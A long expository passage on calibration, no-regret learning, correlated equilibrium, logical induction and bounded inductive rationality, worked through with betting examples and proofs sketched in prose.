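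The minimax proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it, but Foster and Hart describe one that needs little more than a tally. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster records the gap between the number of rainy days and the number that the forecast implied. Suppose it has used 30% on 100 days, 36 of them rainy, for a gap of +6, and 40% on 50 days, 17 of them rainy, for a gap of −3. It now chooses between these two neighbours at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of the gaps, so 30% gets a probability of 1/3 and 40% gets 2/3. Rain widens the gap if the forecaster chose 30% and narrows it if it chose 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. In either case, the two effects nearly cancel on average when the neighbours are close together. If any forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses that one.

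This procedure does not predict what will happen tomorrow. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", since it only ensures that the past record can hardly get worse. This helps an agent without a model of the world, but it also means that a calibrated record is weak evidence that a forecaster understands anything.

### Smooth calibration and leaked forecasts

Randomising does not help a forecaster that publishes its forecasts before others act, or whose random numbers someone can read. Such a forecaster is back in the position that Oakes and Dawid described. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, get around this by using a measure of calibration that pools nearby forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, 80 of them rainy. Ordinary calibration scores the two forecasts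 separately, and both are badly wrong. If one pools them, the forecaster said about 30% on 300 days, and it rained on 90 of those days, or 30%.

With pooling of this kind, a deterministic forecaster can guarantee a small error even if everyone sees each forecast in advance. Suppose a rainmaker makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, so that it rains every other day and every forecast is close to 50%.

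The betting game makes clear what this version gives up. Let a bettor's stake be a function f of the forecast, between −1 and 1, where a negative stake means selling tickets. Ordinary calibration error is the most that any such bettor could have won. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define smooth calibration error by the same sum but allow only stakes that change gradually:

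$$\text{smCE}(T) = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t - p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast, $x_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and f may change by no more than the forecast does. A bettor who buys at 49.99% and sells at 50.01% would win about 50 cents a day from the alternating forecaster, but the smooth measure excludes this strategy because it reverses the bet over a tiny change in the forecast.

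A forecaster can prevent a bettor from profiting if the bettor's stake varies continuously with the forecast. In the game used in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, a player called Skeptic announces before each round how much it would stake at every possible forecast. The forecaster then announces a forecast at which the stake is zero, if there is one. If Skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, because a ticket that costs a full dollar cannot make a profit. If Skeptic would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0%. Skeptic's money never grows, whatever the outcome. This technique is called defensive forecasting, and the survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives online learning algorithms and several kinds of calibration from it. Foster and Hart's tally is closely related, but it has to randomise because the stake of a bettor who responds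 to only one exact forecast jumps at that forecast.

### How fast calibration error can shrink

Hart's argument gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$, and for more than two decades nobody improved on the exponent. An adversary that flips a fair coin each day forces an error of order $\sqrt{T}$, because the frequencies will not come out exactly even. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to $T^{0.528}$. Dagan and colleagues then improved both bounds, with a forecaster whose error grows slightly slower than $T^{2/3}$ and an adversary that forces an error of at least $T^{0.54389}$ without looking at the forecasts.

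Dagan and colleagues turn forecasting into a game on a row of cells, each standing for a range of forecasts. One player picks an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus there to mark the direction of the error the forecaster will build up. The second player may also erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, because a new outcome in that range gives the forecaster a chance to cancel those errors. The fewer signs the second player can leave, the smaller the calibration error. They found a strategy that leaves noticeably fewer signs than there are cells, but did not work out how much it improves the exponent.

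*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the best explicit upper bound, $T^{0.662942288}$, using a simpler strategy for the same game. Ignoring constant factors, that is a calibration error of about 9,500 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the classical rate and about 1,800 for the best lower bound. The true rate could lie anywhere between the lower bound and the new upper bound. The proof uses the minimax theorem, which gives no efficient way to compute the forecasts. For an agent with limited computing power, this matters more than the small improvement in the exponent. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time forecaster that also beats $T^{2/3}$, by an unspecified margin.

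The best achievable error for smooth calibration is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Qiao and Letian Zheng gave a forecaster that achieves this in 2024, and Ji and Gu have now proved that no forecaster can do better. If coin flips decided the weather, a forecaster could offset its past errors by shading its predictions slightly, and its error would grow far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Ji and Gu's adversary instead makes the chance of rain depend on the forecaster's accumulated error, which penalizes shading. Once the error is large, the adversary repeats the same weather until the end so that the forecaster can never recover.

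### From calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium

An agent that always takes the best action according to a calibrated forecast has low swap regret. For example, suppose the agent carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is 70%, because that is the best action at a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on 68% of those days, another action could have been slightly better, but not by much, since the payoffs at 68% are close to those at 70%. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average gain from switching to any other action is at most twice the gap between forecast and frequency. Summed over all forecasts, total swap regret is therefore at most twice the calibration error.

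For this, it is enough that the agent's forecasts are right on average over the rounds in which they lead to each action, even if they are not fully calibrated. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that simply acting on such forecasts is the best policy in the worst case, even for an agent that knows they may be wrong in other ways.

Smooth calibration does not support the argument as it stands. With the alternating forecaster, someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would be wrong every day. Foster and Hart reply that near the threshold the two actions are about equally good by the agent's own forecast, so the agent loses little by randomising between them and moving gradually from one to the other as the forecast changes. An agent that responds in this way can use deterministic forecasts that everybody sees.

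When several agents learn at once, their regret determines what kind of equilibrium they reach. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part, and no player can gain by doing something else. With traffic lights, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go, given that the other driver sees red. Hartline sets out the result, due to Foster and Vohra and to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that players have no swap regret exactly when the record of their play is a correlated equilibrium. The players need no mediator because their shared history correlates their actions. No external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator.

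Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which the players randomise independently, is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for two players, whereas a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium easily. Nau and McCardle connected correlated equilibrium to exploitation by proving that an outside observer cannot make a sure profit from a group of players exactly when the combination of actions they choose has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

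Low external regret alone does not fully protect a learner, since an opponent can sometimes profit by steering it. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that, in two-player games, the no-regret learners that opponents cannot manipulate in this way are exactly those with no swap regret.

### Weaker than coherence, but not in every respect

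A no-regret learner is measured only against a fixed list of alternatives. The commuter's regret does not include a comparison with a taxi that was never on the list. Similarly, suppose a learner guesses successive digits of pi and earns 1 for each correct guess. Each digit turns up in about a tenth of the places, so the best fixed guess gets about 1,000 right over 10,000 rounds, and Hedge can expect to come within about 107 of that. A program that computes pi would get all 10,000 right, but the learner's regret is still low because that program is not on its list. The list can include rules for choosing as well as single actions, and it can be very long because the bound grows only with the logarithm of N. But Hedge has to run every rule in every round, so its computing power limits which rules the list can include.

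Regret is also calculated as if the payoffs available in each round were fixed. It leaves out any effect an action would have had on the payoffs available in later rounds, as when someone saves money or loses a customer's trust.

The losses are averages, so an agent can be very incoherent at any one time. The agent that gave 60% to rain and 60% to no rain lost 20 cents to a bookie whatever the weather, and a calibrated forecaster may do the same on any given day. If it makes both forecasts every day for n days, it gives 60% to 2n events, of which n happen. Its calibration error on those forecasts is 1.2n − n = 0.2n, which equals the bookie's profit in dollars. Calibration therefore limits how long the agent can keep making this mistake.

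The agent also needs no prior and no joint distribution over everything that might happen. Hedge's weights act like probabilities that rise and fall with the evidence, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) writes the update as a posterior computed from a prior over the alternatives. But the bound holds whatever the data, and the learner need not believe that any of the alternatives is true.

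The weaker standard protects against some losses that coherence allows. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian must be certain that its own forecasts will turn out to be calibrated, but that certainty may be misplaced. For example, a coherent agent may be sure that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, independently on each toss, and no run of tails will ever change its mind. If the coin is fair, anyone who sells the agent tickets that pay $1 on heads for 90 cents each gains 40 cents a toss on average. This is not a Dutch book, because the seller would lose money if the coin landed heads every time. A calibrated forecaster would stop losing at that rate, whatever it believed about the coin at the start. Neither coherence nor calibration implies the other. Hartline's remark that rational agents also have no regret is true of agents whose beliefs are right.

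Calibration protects only against bettors who look at nothing but the forecast. If it rains every day for the first half of a period and then stops, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but a bettor who buys a ticket whenever it rained the day before wins 50 cents on almost every wet day. The natural remedy is to require protection against bettors who can use more than the forecast. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) does this with a collection of gamblers with finite budgets, whom the forecaster must keep from making an infinite profit. It takes the idea from logical induction, where the bettors include every trader with a polynomial-time strategy and calibration follows as a by-product.

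## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a forecaster that no trader could exploit using a strategy a computer can work out quickly. They also wanted it to be able to doubt claims about remote digits of pi, which the probability axioms do not allow. They call the result logical induction.

### Prices, proofs and traders

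The theory describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities every day. The probabilities also serve as prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence 75% today, anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The theory defines a market as a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

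The reasoner also has access to a slow source of proofs, called the deductive process. This is any computable procedure that produces a finite list of sentences each day and never removes a sentence. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A good reasoner should do better than wait for the list.

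On any given day the list leaves many possibilities open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has had time to find. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is false in some plausible worlds until its proof appears on the list.

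A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, and it must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a set of formulas that calculate how many shares to buy or sell from the history of prices, including today's, rather than a fixed list of orders. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the extra cent whatever A means.

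The formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price cannot cause a sudden jump in an order. In effect, traders can use prices only to finite precision.

### What counts as exploitation

To find out how a trader is doing on day n, one adds up its cash and its shares and values the total in each plausible world. The results are its plausible net worth, and the definition of exploitation looks at all of them, over all days:

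$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

Here $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is the cash and shares the trader gained or gave up on day i at the market's prices, $D_n$ is the list of sentences proved by day n, $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is the set of worlds plausible on day n, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ is the value of a holding in the world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it.

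Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is down at most $4.50 before then, in the worlds where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader is up $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded.

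A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Let A and B be two such sentences, and suppose that "A or B" has a proof. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, although none of the shares will ever pay out. The gain from one such purchase is finite, so it isn't exploitation, but the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase if the market keeps offering those prices.

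A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are limited. A trader that buys a share of an undecidable sentence every day at 50 cents doesn't exploit the market, because its possible gains and losses are both unlimited. A trader that profits on every round of buying and selling but risks ten times as much on each round as on the last doesn't exploit it either, for the same reason.

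### How to find such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that it produces a logical inductor for every deductive process. The algorithm simulates an economy of traders and sets prices at which the traders as a group gain almost nothing.

The algorithm first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't finished by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list at least once.

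The algorithm then gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and has lost $6 in the worst plausible world. If its next orders could lose another $8 in that world, the algorithm halves them. A trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world cannot trade again. The budget makes no difference to a trader whose losses would never have reached it. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so it still exploits the market under a large enough budget.

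Nobody knows in advance how large that budget has to be, so each trader enters many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm combines all these versions into a single trader called the trading firm. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, so trader 3 with a budget of $5 gets 1/256. The weights shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because it gets a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on everything else.

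The algorithm must now set prices that the firm cannot exploit. Since the firm's orders are formulas, the algorithm can calculate what the firm would do at any prices before setting them. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it for nothing, so the firm cannot make money in any world.

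The exact prices may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains no more than 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n in any world. The firm can therefore gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than $1 in total. So neither the firm nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

The reasoner in this construction is much slower than any one of its adversaries because it has to simulate them. The polynomial limit on the traders' running time is a convenience, and the same method works with other limits. Limiting traders to n<sup>2</sup> steps, for example, would give a faster reasoner that detects fewer patterns.

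### The sentence "my price is below 50 cents"

The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices. So for each day n there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the share is worth $1 and traders profit by buying. If the price is 50 cents or more, the share is worth nothing and traders profit by selling. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would stop the trading.

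Continuity rules out such traders. A trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order smoothly in between. Its order must then be zero at some price, here 50 cents, and the market maker can set that price. As the days pass, the firm takes in more traders with sharper strategies, and the price of each day's new sentence has to lie closer and closer to 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents, and the share of these sentences that turn out true keeps returning to about 80%. Predicting whether the price will fall just above or just below the threshold is as hard for a trader as predicting a biased coin.

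A logical inductor can handle these sentences because it only has to withstand bettors whose stakes change gradually as prices change. The same restriction protects Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster from an adversary who controls the rain. An opponent who could read the prices exactly would win about 50 cents a day, so the guarantee depends on what the adversary can observe as well as on how fast it can compute.

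### What the criterion guarantees

Every logical inductor's prices converge, whether or not it uses the algorithm above. To see why, suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it when the price rose above 60. It would make at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40 cents, so in the long run it would exploit the market. The trader doesn't have to predict when the next swing will come, because the two thresholds are part of its program.

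The full proof changes this strategy in two ways. The trader buys gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60, so that its orders vary continuously with the price. It also never owns more than one share, since otherwise it might buy ever larger batches, with no limit on its risk.

Other traders enforce coherence in the limit. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 10 cents a day by buying a share each day. If A and B could not both be true, and the price of "A or B" did not settle at the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day. The limiting prices therefore obey the probability axioms, with theorems at $1, contradictions at $0, and undecidable sentences strictly in between. If an undecidable sentence's price fell towards 0, a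 trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would own as many shares as it liked for less than $1 in total, and each would be worth $1 in worlds that no proof will ever rule out.

Coherence in the limit alone is easy to achieve. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0 until its proof turned up, or give 100% to two incompatible claims until someone refuted one. The more important results are about what a logical inductor believes before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, one can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Because the sentences themselves are quick to write down, the price on day n of the sentence about input n still approaches $1 as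 n grows, however long the proofs are. If it kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make more than a cent of profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy would have had good reason to believe the next one before he could verify it. The theorem guarantees that this eventually happens for every such pattern, but it doesn't bound how long it takes.

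Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. For the same program, the probabilities of outputs 0, 1 and 2 will add up to nearly 1 on day n, even if nothing yet indicates which is right. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true and the groups are quick to write down, each group's probabilities will add up to nearly 3. The same holds for any linear inequality among truth values that can be generated in polynomial time.

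When there is no usable pattern, a logical inductor relies on frequencies. For example, no efficient method can predict sufficiently distant digits of pi. As the digits get more distant, the probability the inductor assigns to a digit being a 7, before that digit is known, approaches 10%. The probability goes to 0 or 1 only when the digit is known. Similarly, someone who cannot yet compute the digit that decides whether Lipman's box holds $200 could value the box at about $180.

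A qualified form of calibration also follows. If a logical inductor gives a probability of about 80% infinitely often in a sequence of decidable sentences, and the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, then it converges to about 80%. But the proportion may never converge. Suppose a sequence consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, and for each block a different distant digit of pi decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. Giving each sentence 50% is sensible, but the inductor will seem far too pessimistic after a long block of true sentences and far too optimistic after a longer block of false ones. In such cases, its record is only guaranteed to return close to calibration infinitely often.

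The guarantee improves when a polynomial-time program can determine whether earlier sentences are true before the inductor has to price the next one. The inductor's average error then goes to zero, both over the whole sequence and over any part of it that an efficient trader could single out. This is much more protection than ordinary calibration gives.

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that no proof of a contradiction exists up to any length given by a computable function. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor disprove their own consistency.

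### What the criterion leaves out

These guarantees all concern the long run. A logical inductor whose prices were all set to zero on the 23rd day would still be a logical inductor. Changing the prices on finitely many days can give a trader only a finite gain, and the criterion forbids only unbounded gains. So the criterion allows any amount of incoherence on a particular day. On day 17 an inductor might assign 12% to "A and B" and 1% to B, which would make the conditional probability of A given B 1,200% if it weren't capped.

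The algorithm is also useless in practice. Every day it runs more programs for longer and searches blindly through lists of prices, and there is no computable way to predict how long the price of a theorem will take to get close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. Solomonoff induction can't be run either, but it influenced practical methods that combine many predictors.

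A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences, but it has no utilities and makes no choices. It does not determine which sentences are worth thinking about, or when further thought is no longer worth the effort. This leaves Savage's question about the bettor and the remote digit of pi partly unanswered, because an inductor gives a sensible probability for the digit but no rule for whether to compute it. The criterion also does not cover money pumps that exploit cyclic or incomplete preferences, since traders can buy and sell only shares in sentences.

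### Is coherence the wrong demand?

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the form of the Dutch book argument but weaken its premise, so that a reasoner is faulted only for losses that an efficient trader can reliably cause. They list 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm for just two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, and ten more followed. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what it means to reason well with limited time, much as the Dutch book theorem supports probability theory by deriving several axioms from a single requirement.

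Abram Demski, who co-developed the theory of bounded inductive rationality, expands on this point in his essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020). The name and the central idea come from Richard Jeffrey. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational agent changes its beliefs by becoming certain of some observation and then giving every other claim the probability it previously had conditional on that observation. Jeffrey objected that experience doesn't always provide such certainties. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green rather than blue without learning any statement for certain. Demski adds that people also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. Logical induction gives him a precise model of a reasoner that does so and still resists exploitation.

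The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for the Bayesian rule as well. Suppose an agent would pay 60 cents today for a ticket on rain that is refunded if the barometer doesn't fall, but plans to value a rain ticket at only 50 cents if the barometer falls. A bookie can sell the agent the first ticket and, if the barometer falls, buy a rain ticket back for 50 cents, gaining 10 cents. By also making a small bet with the agent that the barometer won't fall, the bookie can profit either way. The argument needs a list of the possible observations and a plan for each that the bookie knows. A mathematician about to spend a week on a conjecture has no such plan, because having one would mean having already done the work.

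In that case, the agent must still meet a weaker requirement, that its beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. If an agent prices a ticket at 50 cents today and anyone can see that it will price it at 60 tomorrow, a trader can buy now and sell then. Logical inductors come to meet this requirement. For any sequence of sentences that is quick to write down, the price on day n approaches the inductor's expectation of the price on a chosen later day as n grows. Logical inductors also learn to trust their later probabilities over their present ones, which makes them a possible model of deference. So an agent can avoid reliable losses from changes of mind without following Bayes' rule, as long as it doesn't know in advance which way its beliefs will change.

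Logical inductors converge to coherent beliefs, but a reasoner that started with an inductor's final prices and never changed them would be coherent and still fail the criterion. This counts against a defender of coherence who replies that coherence is still the goal and the criterion only describes a good way to approach it. Suppose the language has ten new symbols, each standing for a claim that the axioms don't mention. The ten claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and coherent prices for these combinations add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than a tenth of a cent. A trader can spend a dollar on each combination in turn and sell it back to the reasoner the next day at the same price. When it reaches the cheapest one, it holds at least 1,000 shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. With more symbols, its possible gains grow without limit, and it never has more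 than a dollar at risk. An actual inductor's prices are still moving when the trader buys, so the trader can't count on getting its dollar back.

This might instead be a reason to doubt the criterion. The trader gets rich only on paper, in a world that it cannot identify in advance and that no proof will ever confirm. One might want a definition of exploitation that ignores such gains, and the fixed coherent prices might then count as unexploitable. Still, the example shows that an agent can be free from Dutch books without being free from exploitation in this sense, and vice versa.

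The appeal to limited time is less secure. A logical inductor is computable, unlike full coherence over arithmetic, but no person or machine could run the known algorithm for long. Even an agent that could would have no guarantee about its current beliefs. The criterion shows that a reasoner can be safe from efficient traders in the long run without being coherent at each moment, but it is much less help to someone who has to decide soon.

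## From beliefs to choices: bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor sets prices but makes no decisions. An agent that takes whichever option has the highest expected payoff at the inductor's prices can fail even in a trivial problem. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 every day. It estimates each option's payoff from the prices of conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition turns out false. A wealthy trader sets these prices by betting that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same every day. The prices meet the standard for a logical inductor even though the agent gives up $5 a day forever.

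Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out the difficulty that an agent never observes what an option it didn't take would have paid. One remedy is to take every option occasionally at random, so that the agent discovers that the $10 pays $10. But some options are disastrous even if taken once, and a random choice can have different consequences from a deliberate one. For example, suppose the agent also gets $100 a day multiplied by the probability that the inductor gives to its taking the $5. If it reliably took the $5, it would get about $105 a day. But whenever it experiments, the inductor has already set that probability, so the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets little more than $10 a day.

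### Promises and tests

The theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids the question of what rewards untaken options would have given. In each round, the agent picks one of a set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each rival hypothesis also specifies an option and an estimate of its reward, but only the agent's choice is carried out. A bounded inductive agent has to meet two conditions.

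The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round t and $r_t$ the reward it gets, then

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may ignore a hypothesis that does this only finitely many times. If a hypothesis keeps doing it, the agent must keep testing it, which means taking the option it recommends. Let M be the set of test rounds and $h_t$ the hypothesis's promise in round t. The hypothesis's record is

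$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that makes better promises only if the agent's tests keep showing that those promises are false and this record falls without limit.

If the agent ignored promises and followed whichever rule had earned the most when tested, its choice would depend on when it tested each rule. Suppose the agent's reward is the number it picks from a list. One rule picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one. If the agent tests the first rule on the list 0.1 and 0.4, and the second on the list 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. Promises correct for this because they can vary with the list. The first rule can promise 0.4 on the first list and 0.9 on the second, and it will always earn what it promises.

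### A digit of pi or a sure payment

Each condition alone constrains the agent's choices only a little, but together they constrain them a lot. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a payment of $x_t$ and an option that pays the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of pi (0 or 1). Once the digits are too far out to compute, the agent should choose the digit option when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above.

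Avoiding overestimation does not achieve this, because an agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, and its estimates would still be right on average.

We now add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record is 0 on any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$, and it must earn that much on average to avoid overestimating, which it could still do by always taking the payment.

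We can then add hypotheses that always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2, such as 0.49 or 0.499. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the rounds in which it tests these hypotheses will have about as many ones as zeros. The hypotheses earn slightly more than they promise, so their records rise, and the agent's estimate must end up at least as high as each promise. In the long run, its estimate is at least the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$, and the agent has to earn its estimate on average. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent has to average at least 0.65, which requires switching between the payment and the digit, since always taking the payment would earn 0.55 and always taking the digit 0.5.

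A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises a reward of 1 does no harm in the long run, because it loses about 0.5 per test and the agent can therefore reject it in nearly every round.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computable agent can meet both conditions. Their agent holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round, using virtual money:

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
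2. The agent takes the highest bidder's option and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose the options always pay 0.4 and 0.7. An honest hypothesis recommends the 0.7 option and promises 0.7. A dishonest one recommends the 0.4 option, promises 0.9 and starts with 2 units of money. The dishonest hypothesis wins three auctions, loses 0.5 each time and is left with 0.5. The honest one then outbids it and breaks even in every round it wins. The dishonest one can win again only after its allowances bring its money back above 0.7.

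Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that no run of bad luck excludes it for good, but the total the agent hands out per round must shrink to zero. One suitable rule gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i<sup>2</sup>) in round n. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the allowances it has handed out. These come to about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must have less money than it promises. Since its allowances add up without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the auctions it won, which are its tests.

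Testing hypotheses sooner allows less accurate reward estimates. Under this rule, the tenth hypothesis would have to save for about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds before it could outbid a rival that always bids 0.5. If the allowance is 1/(√n·i<sup>2</sup>) instead, the hypothesis needs only about 660 rounds, but the limit on overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.1 a round.

Testing hypotheses also has a drawback that logical induction avoids. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Oesterheld explains that a prediction market can try out an unknown trader by giving it a tiny sum, which barely moves the prices. A decision is all or nothing, so testing a terrible hypothesis means doing what it recommends. He compares this to advice to exercise more, since someone who ignores it will never learn whether it was right.

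The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, because the agent only has to find the highest bid, whereas a logical inductor has to search for its prices. But the agent must be slower than the hypotheses it covers. Suppose an agent covered every hypothesis that runs within some time limit and also ran within that limit itself. One of those hypotheses could then simulate the agent, recommend an option that the agent does not take and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would fail the second condition. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent has to exceed the limit, but the factor by which it does so can grow as slowly as one likes.

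### What the criterion guarantees

The argument about the sure payment applies much more widely. Suppose one option in each round pays at least L, where L may change from round to round, and a hypothesis can quickly identify that option and calculate L. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, because an agent that can keep L by refusing to trade will average at least L in the long run, whatever a trader offers.

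A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent, whether they come from dice or from digits of pi. If these payoffs average μ, the agent learns to earn at least μ on average. When the expected values of lotteries are quick to compute, it learns to choose the lottery with the highest expected value, so it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser in these cases.

The results are less definite when two such agents play a game against each other. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, and no-regret learners end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two bounded inductive agents can instead settle arbitrarily close to full cooperation. The same holds for any other outcome that gives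 each agent more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the long run, neither agent averages less than that guaranteed amount.

In the proof, both agents always estimate a reward of, say, 0.5, and cooperate in most rounds. In occasional random rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that predict more than 0.5 while the other plays whatever is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting then earns 0.25, so its record falls with every test and the agent may reject it.

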